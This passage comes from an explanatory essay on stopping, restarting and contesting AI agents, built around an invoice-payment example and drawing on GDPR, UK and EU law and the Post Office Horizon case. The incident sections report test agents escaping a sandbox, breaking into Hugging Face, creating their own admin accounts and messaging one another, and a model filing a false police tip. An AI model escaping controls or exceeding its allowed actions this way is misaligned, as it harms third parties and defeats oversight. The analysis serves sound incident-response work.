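
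Most of the 333 payments may be correct, but staff have to treat them all as suspect until someone finds the cause. At ten minutes each, checking them takes about 56 hours. Deciding 43 minutes sooner leaves 154 to check, which takes about 26 hours, some 30 hours less.

A delay at the bank would also help. If the bank held every payment for an hour and could freeze the whole queue on request, all 154 payments would still be in the queue when the agent stopped. With the slower decision, 250 of the 333 payments would still be in the queue, and 83 would already have been sent.

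Once the decision takes two minutes, detection accounts for 30 of the remaining 37 minutes. A well-made fraud would probably take longer to detect. The $300,000 fraud lasted two weeks, so deciding 43 minutes sooner would have made almost no difference. The company should spend its money on nightly tests and calls to suppliers to guard against that kind of fault.

Software can sometimes remove most of the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects models trying to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The invoice company could pause its agent automatically after an unusual number of payments to recently changed accounts. An automatic pause works only for faults that someone has anticipated, and a fraudster who redirects four payments a day might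 never trigger it.

### One stop, two companies

The break-in at Hugging Face shows what can happen when the organisation under attack does not control the agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, when agents got out of the test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report by OpenAI give these dates:

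| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the tests, and on-call staff advise that they can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
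| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything running on the main model's family has shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version from that family and shuts it down |

Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It could protect its own systems but could not switch off agents running on OpenAI's computers, and agents there went on to attack OpenAI's research network. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared stolen credentials and other traces and connected the intrusion to the agents on OpenAI's computers.

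The NCSC advises organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, for instance by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. This would have helped Hugging Face, though an agent that has escaped its controls may remove the label. An ordinary deployer can do this easily. The invoice company could put the agent's name and the duty officer's phone number on every payment notice, so a supplier who sees something odd knows whom to call.

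OpenAI was also slow to stop the tests. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and gained administrator rights over a research cluster. The invoice agent would have made about 1,400 payments in that time. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because responders had to work out which activity had caused the alert, but they could have paused the tests while they investigated.

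Withdrawing credentials took longer still, because the agents had created some of their own. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had set up. In a separate test on 19 July, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents left behind. A company that revokes only the credentials it issued can therefore leave agents a way to regain access. After stopping the invoice agent, IT staff should look for every account, key and scheduled job created under its identity.

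The June decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. The tests were supposed to involve hacking, so suspicious activity probably looked normal to the people on call. OpenAI says that another team had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not realise how significant those messages were.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This is a considerable improvement because responders who are still unsure are now expected to pause it. The invoice agent would still make 125 payments in half an hour, so its clerk should pause it first and investigate afterwards.

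### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

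Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the company ended the testing process responsible and added a validation check for future tests. The tip never reached an investigator because the police website had marked it as spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

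Most of the delay was in detection, but the nine days are harder to excuse because Anthropic already knew what its model had sent. Anthropic may have wanted to finish checking for similar cases, but only the police could establish whether anyone had acted on the tip. Telling the people affected is therefore part of finding the damage, as well as a courtesy. If the invoice agent pays the wrong account, the company should call the bank and the real supplier the same day, even if it can only say that something went wrong.

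The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Models had also submitted other sensitive forms, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal, notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

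Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This is a partial stop, because evaluations that don't need the internet can continue. But the cutoff doesn't cover ordinary internal work, which is what a researcher was using the model for in at least one of the reported cases.

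Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that models might have reached the internet. But the earliest of those incidents dated from April, about three months before the halt.

### Rehearsing the stop

A company that has never stopped its agent doesn't know how long it takes to stop it. In its earlier guidance, from May 2026, the NCSC asks for incident plans that cover an agent's failure, misuse and loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The six agencies recommend testing the procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent.

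To rehearse a stop, the invoice company's risk manager could set up a test supplier whose bank account belongs to the company, and have the agent pay it €1 every few minutes. A colleague then phones the accounts desk, pretending to be a supplier whose money has gone missing. The risk manager records when the clerk recognises the problem, when someone orders the halt and when the last payment leaves. The time of the last payment must come from the bank. If a €1 payment arrives after the dashboard shows the agent as stopped, the company has found a gap in its stop procedure.

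The company should hold one rehearsal while the duty officer is at lunch with their phone off, and another late in the day, when the vendor's emergency number may lead to a recorded message. It should repeat the rehearsals after any vendor update that affects the stop control. A ten-minute halt delays about 42 payments, and few of those delays will be noticed.

Staff also need to practise the later steps. They could take yesterday's payments, pretend that 30 are wrong, and work out which ones the bank can still recall, whom to call and which records to correct. They can do this without stopping the agent, and they will find out whether anyone has the bank's out-of-hours number.

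### Paying suppliers by hand

Suppliers still need to be paid while the agent is stopped. The company no longer employs enough clerks to do all the agent's work, but it doesn't have to pay every invoice on the day it arrives. If 200 of the day's 2,000 invoices are urgent, because they are due or a small supplier depends on the money, one clerk spending two minutes on each can process them in just under seven hours. A second person should release the payments.

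This works only if the company has prepared for it. The clerk needs a bank login that still works after IT security has revoked the agent's, a list of urgent suppliers that someone keeps up to date, and enough recent practice to match invoices without help.

The agent may be able to continue part of its work. The six agencies recommend designing systems for "graceful degradation", so that they keep some functions when others fail. The invoice agent could keep matching invoices to orders while a person releases the payments. That is reasonable if the fault concerns bank details, but not if the agent has been inventing matches, because the person would be relying on those matches to release payments.

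The backlog is itself a risk. If the company pays 200 invoices a day by hand for five days, 9,000 others pile up. New invoices already fill the agent's eight-hour day, so it would have to run four extra hours each evening for nine days to clear the backlog. Fewer people are watching in the evening, and the NCSC suggests limiting agents to office hours until their controls have proved effective. It would be safer to hire temporary staff, or to warn suppliers with less urgent invoices that their payments will be late.

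### Before the agent restarts

After a confirmed fault, staff should restart an agent only once they have found the cause, tested the repair and reduced the agent's permissions, and someone who doesn't need the agent back has approved the restart.

OpenAI's July restart shows the risk of fixing known weaknesses and restarting agents before understanding what the agents were doing. Before the tests resumed on 7 July, the company had rebuilt the compromised service, removed a shared credential and blocked the routes to the internet it knew about. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet by another route. The company had not yet understood that agents were persistently looking for a way out and sharing what they found.

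The invoice company could make a similar mistake by teaching its agent to reject only the letter that fooled it, since the next fraudster will write a different one. The test should include forged letters in several styles, forged emails and a changed account number on an otherwise genuine invoice. If the agent accepts any of them, it was probably fooled because it trusts documents to prove who sent them, and the fix is to verify every new account independently.

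Reducing an agent's permissions after a failure protects the company if it has misdiagnosed the fault. The six agencies advise reducing an agent's autonomy and access after failures, and increasing them only in stages. The invoice agent might return to work only during office hours, with a limit of 200 payments a day and no power to change bank details. If reviewers find no serious error for a week, the limit could rise to 500. A week without serious errors is modest evidence, especially about rare faults, so the agent should not regain the power to change bank details just because it has paid familiar suppliers correctly.

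If nobody finds the cause, the company should restart the agent only if it can no longer cause the same loss. For example, the agent might be allowed to prepare payments but not release them. If the restricted agent saves too little work to be worthwhile, the company should replace it.

At the invoice company, the risk manager approves restarts. OpenAI also plans to specify who may approve bringing systems back after an incident. By late August it was resuming work gradually, but its largest planned training run of the kind it had paused was still on hold while smaller runs tested the new safeguards. The company described the cost as significant.

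Before approving the restart, the risk manager should see in writing the cause, the test results, the agent's new permissions and the list of affected payments. The list should show that someone has checked every suspect payment and contacted each supplier whose money went to the wrong place. The company need not have recovered all the money by then, because that could take months.

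## Challenging what an agent has done

Before a restart, the risk manager reads the list of affected payments, which contains only the errors the company has found. Some errors are obvious only to the other party. A supplier that did the work knows its invoice was genuine, but the company sees a rejected invoice and probably assumes the agent stopped a fraud.

Contestation lets that supplier object and get a review that can change the result. Shi and DiFranzo found that public documents about agents hardly ever describe a procedure for this, so companies will mostly have to design their own.

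### A rejected invoice

Suppose a self-employed electrician repairs the lights in the company's warehouse and sends an invoice for €3,600. The agent looks for a delivery record and finds none, because repairs don't produce one. It rejects the invoice as a suspected fraud and flags the electrician's account, so the next invoice will be rejected too.

The electrician needs seven things to put this right:

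| Step | What the company provides | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message that an AI agent rejected the invoice | The electrician assumes the payment is late and waits |
| Reference | A number that leads to this rejection in the log | Accounts can't find the case and asks for the invoice again, which the agent rejects again |
| Reasons | The fact that no delivery record exists | The electrician sends proof of identity, which was never the problem |
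| Route | An address that reaches the people who handle rejections | The message sits in a general inbox |
| Reviewer | A person who can approve the invoice and remove the flag | A sympathetic clerk explains the rejection but can't change it |
| Deadline | An answer within five working days | The case stays "under review" while the electrician's rent falls due |
| Remedy | Payment, any interest owed and a corrected record | The company pays this invoice, and the agent rejects the next one |

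One short message can cover most of this. It could tell the electrician that an AI agent rejected the invoice because it found no delivery record, give the reference number, and promise that a person who can release the payment will answer within five working days. Shi and DiFranzo recommend linking the contact point to the record of the action instead of to a general feedback queue.

Giving reasons can help fraudsters. If the company explains that an invoice failed because it was €40 above a threshold, a fraudster will ask for €50 less next time. The company can usually tell the supplier which document is missing without revealing how the agent scores suspicion. If even that would help a criminal, the reviewer can phone the supplier on a number already on file and ask about the work.

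Review is the step that companies are most likely to fake. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers it in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) called *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The reviewer should have the training to understand the system's limits, see the data it used, consider any new evidence from the person affected, and have the authority to change the decision. Spot checks do not count, because the person affected has to be able to start the review. The invoice company could check 100 payments a day and still have no procedure for the electrician to request a review.

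A good remedy also covers people who were affected but never complained. If the agent rejects invoices that lack a delivery record, it has probably also rejected invoices from cleaners and accountants, whose services don't usually produce one. The reviewer should search the log for every rejection made for the same reason, then have someone correct the rule.

### Who may demand reasons

A company can't owe an explanation to everyone who asks for one. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give a philosophical account of who is entitled to one. They argue that being answerable means being open to a demand for reasons, so somebody else must have the power to make that demand. They call this power "standing" and say people have it when the person in charge of the agent had a duty, because of their role, to protect those people's interests.

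Their example is a research group leader whose agent handles correspondence. Each decision to decline a meeting looks sensible, but over a week the agent mostly turns away students who need supervision. The students can demand an answer because supervising them is part of the leader's job. They keep that right even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed their requests. A company therefore can't justify refusing the electrician a review by saying "the model is too complex to explain".

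Answering is different from accepting blame. The leader might justify the refusals, excuse them, show that the agent did not cause the harm, or apologise. Baum and colleagues think the duty to answer holds even if nobody was at fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee, since they had no chance to act on the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type.

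This reply is convincing for a company that chose to let an agent reject invoices, particularly since the company owes only an answer at this stage. It would be less convincing as a reason to punish somebody, which they don't propose. Their account covers one person supervising an agent, and they explicitly leave institutions for later work, so applying it to a company stretches it somewhat.

Some people also lack standing to demand reasons, such as a competitor who wants to know how the agent detects fraud. The electrician's apprentice, whose wages depend on the invoice, is a harder case, but can reasonably turn to the electrician. As Baum and colleagues acknowledge, standing does little for people without the resources to use it. Many small suppliers would write off €200 rather than spend a day arguing about it, so a challenge should be free and take a few minutes.

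### Customers and other outsiders

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In an older post on auditing AI, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned that these safeguards can't be token gestures.

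Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make the article harder to avoid. In 2023 the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a company can't always avoid the article by having an employee sign at the end. In 2025, in a case about a customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract, it held that people can obtain an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough.

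Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the UK has moved from prohibiting most significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement to permitting most of them with safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions made since 5 February 2026. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions using sensitive information such as health data. For other decisions of this kind, the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask.

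The ICO's draft, on which it consulted until 29 May 2026, gives organisations one month to act on a challenge and up to two more if the case is complex. A month may be tolerable for a loan application, but an electrician waiting for €3,600 needs a faster answer. Since 19 June 2026, UK organisations have also had to follow a statutory procedure for data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

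It is unclear whether these rules cover the rejected invoice. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains that, under the draft, a system makes a decision of this kind if it evaluates information about someone and passes judgement, but not if it merely applies a rule set by a person. An agent that rejects every invoice without an order number is therefore not making such a decision, but one that judges an electrician's invoice suspicious probably is. The effect must also be significant, and the draft accepts that this varies from person to person. If a company can't confidently identify who would be seriously affected, it should apply the safeguards to everyone.

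These rules protect only individuals, so they don't cover a packaging supplier that trades as a limited company, though it can sue for the debt. The invoice company should still give both suppliers the same procedure, because sorting them by legal form would take longer than answering them.

Companies may also be wrong about whether they make automated decisions. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported making them in 2024. But many organisations describe their systems as decision support. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. The sample was small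 and covered only hiring, but the finding is a reason to distrust the 1% figure. An applicant can't ask for a review if the employer believes a person made the decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act grants a narrower right, to an explanation but not a review. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took a real part.

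Lawmakers postponed the chapter on high-risk systems. The article is in a different chapter, but it depends on the postponed one to define which systems are high-risk, so people probably can't rely on it before 2 December 2027. Even then, it probably wouldn't help the electrician, because Annex III doesn't cover paying suppliers.

### Workers managed by software

The most detailed rights belong to people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, makes it easier for them to establish that they are employees. Its rules on automated management also cover people who are genuinely self-employed. These rules apply to systems that make or support decisions, so the usual argument over whether a human was involved does not arise.

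| When | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| By the first working day | Explain in writing which automated systems affect the worker, the main factors they use and the grounds for suspending an account |
| By the date a serious decision takes effect | Give written reasons, for example for a suspension or refused pay |
| Within two weeks of a request for review | Send a precise, reasoned reply in writing |
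| Within two weeks of a decision that infringes the worker's rights | Correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible |
| At least every two years | Evaluate the effects of automated decisions, with workers' representatives taking part |

A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Workers can also discuss a decision with a contact person who has the competence, training and authority for the job.

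The platform must employ enough people to oversee its systems. These overseers need competence, training and authority, including the power to override automated decisions. The European Union also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. This protection is unusual, and it is valuable because reversing a suspension may annoy a manager who wanted fewer suspicious accounts. The invoice company could copy it with a one-sentence promise that no reviewer will suffer for deciding in a supplier's favour.

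The directive's two deadlines are inconsistent. If a driver asks for a review ten days after a suspension, the platform can reply as late as day 24, but it should have corrected an unlawful suspension by day 14. The directive also doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the original decision. The right to review excludes workers who count as business users under a separate EU regulation on online platforms, which could leave out some self-employed people who sell services to consumers.

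Requiring a human to make the decision also does not guarantee that they will consider it carefully. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's removal of drivers its software had flagged for fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and applied Article 22. To pass the same test, a platform should be able to show what its reviewers looked at and how often they disagree with the software.

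Most of these rights don't yet exist in national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt them, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). A few others already had some of the rules. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that eight states, including Germany, had not even published a draft by late November. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but that won't help a driver suspended this week. The driver generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, but can still use Article 22.

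Workers can also act together. A union that sees 500 suspensions could notice a pattern that a single driver would miss, such as most of them following complaints from the same few customers. Under the directive, platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the reasonable costs of an expert to help the representatives. Governments may also let unions and employers agree on more specific rules.

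In Spain, the unions CCOO and UGT signed an agreement with the delivery company Just Eat in 2021 that entitles workers' representatives to information about the algorithms used to manage riders. There is a lack of good evidence on whether this has changed decisions about individual riders.

The directive doesn't cover the invoice company's staff because the company isn't a platform. But if the company used an agent to allocate work to its payments reviewers based on their past behaviour, or to score their performance, the system would probably count as high-risk under Annex III. The reviewers would then have a right to an explanation under Article 86 once the high-risk rules apply.

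### Work done in an employee's name

An employee may also need to challenge something an agent did on their behalf. Suppose the invoice agent emails the electrician from the warehouse manager's account to say that the manager has no record of the repair, although the manager watched the electrician do it. The electrician now thinks the manager is lying, and the company's records support that impression.

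The laws on automated decisions fit this case badly, because the agent has made no decision about the manager. The manager could ask the company to correct inaccurate personal data, but an email already sent can't be corrected the way a database field can. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a colleague affected by an agent's work may know that a record has changed but not that an agent changed it. They argue that people should be able to challenge a message sent in their name without needing the original instructions to the agent.

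The company therefore has to write its own rule. The agent should send messages under its own name wherever possible. If it acts in an employee's name, the employee should get a copy immediately and be able to withdraw or correct it. Any correction should go to everyone who received the original, and the log should show that the employee disowned the message. The head of accounts payable, who owns the agent, should not be the only judge of such a dispute because they may prefer to believe that the manager forgot.

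The same rule should cover an employee's area of work. If the agent approves 30 invoices for the warehouse and the warehouse manager disputes two, those two should not count against the warehouse's budget until somebody has checked them. Otherwise the manager has to answer for spending that the agent approved.

### Horizon and the missing records

The UK's Post Office scandal shows the harm that can result when an organisation holds the records and the people it accuses can't test them. Horizon, which Fujitsu built, was ordinary accounting software, not an AI agent. The Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. The subpostmasters who ran those branches generally had a contractual duty to make good the shortfalls it showed. Some of the shortfalls were false, but the Post Office demanded the money anyway and prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. By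 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, most of them brought by the Post Office.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He represented himself, and in 2007 a judge held that he was bound by the accounts he had signed unless he could show they were wrong. The judgment left him with costs of about £321,000 and bankrupted him.

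Castleton knew what the Post Office alleged and had a number to call, but nobody who answered could or would find that Horizon was at fault, and he could not prove it himself. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied for years that they could. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

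Subpostmasters could test Horizon properly only after 555 of them sued together, with money from an outside funder. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu could alter branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds of convictions at once.

A complaints form would not have protected subpostmasters, because the Post Office had a strong interest in defending Horizon and its own investigators were unlikely to conclude that the system was unreliable. Subpostmasters needed the error log, an independent expert with access to the system, and a rule requiring the Post Office to prove first that its records were sound. The Platform Work Directive provides part of this by letting courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential.

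At the invoice company, the person in Castleton's position might be a payments reviewer whose account shows an approval for a forged invoice. Before disciplining the reviewer, the company should hand over the log entry, a copy of what the screen displayed, and the list of known faults in that version of the agent. It should also have to show that neither the agent nor another person could have recorded the approval. If the vendor holds some of this evidence and won't release it, the company should drop the accusation.

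### Slow reviews and frivolous claims

Managers may object that an agent taking thousands of decisions a day will produce more complaints than people can review, many of them frivolous. There is little good evidence on challenges to AI agents, but American health insurance gives some idea of the numbers. In 2023, insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme, which mainly covers older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

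Both people and software make these decisions, so the figures don't measure the accuracy of AI. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so the 88% of refusals that went unappealed were probably wrong less often. Still, nothing here suggests that many appeals are frivolous. The larger problem seems to be that too few people appeal.

Suppose the invoice agent rejects 60 invoices a day. If suppliers challenge 12% of them, the company has about seven challenges to review, which takes a little over two hours at 20 minutes each. Suppliers want their money and may complain more often than patients do. If they challenged all 60, the reviews would take 20 hours, or a full day's work for two and a half people. A company that can't spare that time should let the agent reject fewer invoices and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

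Reviewing challenges can also find errors faster than random checks. If 1% of payments are wrong and each random check takes ten minutes, reviewers need about 1,000 minutes to find an error. If each challenge takes 20 minutes to review and only one in five is justified, they need about 100 minutes. The company can't rely on complaints alone, because fraudsters won't report the agent's errors and a supplier it pays twice may not either.

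Some challenges will come from fraudsters trying to get a forged invoice released, so the reviewer must verify the work and the bank account as carefully as for any other payment, however angry the caller is. The company can require a reference number and one piece of evidence, and it can close a repeated complaint that adds nothing new. It shouldn't charge a fee or demand a lawyer's letter, because either would deter the electrician more than it would deter an organised fraudster.

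The company should count how often reviewers reverse the agent's decisions and record why. The ICO notes that regular reversals may point to a fault in the system. A low reversal rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate. To check it, the risk manager could give 20 closed challenges to someone outside accounts payable, without showing them the original results, and see how many they would decide differently.
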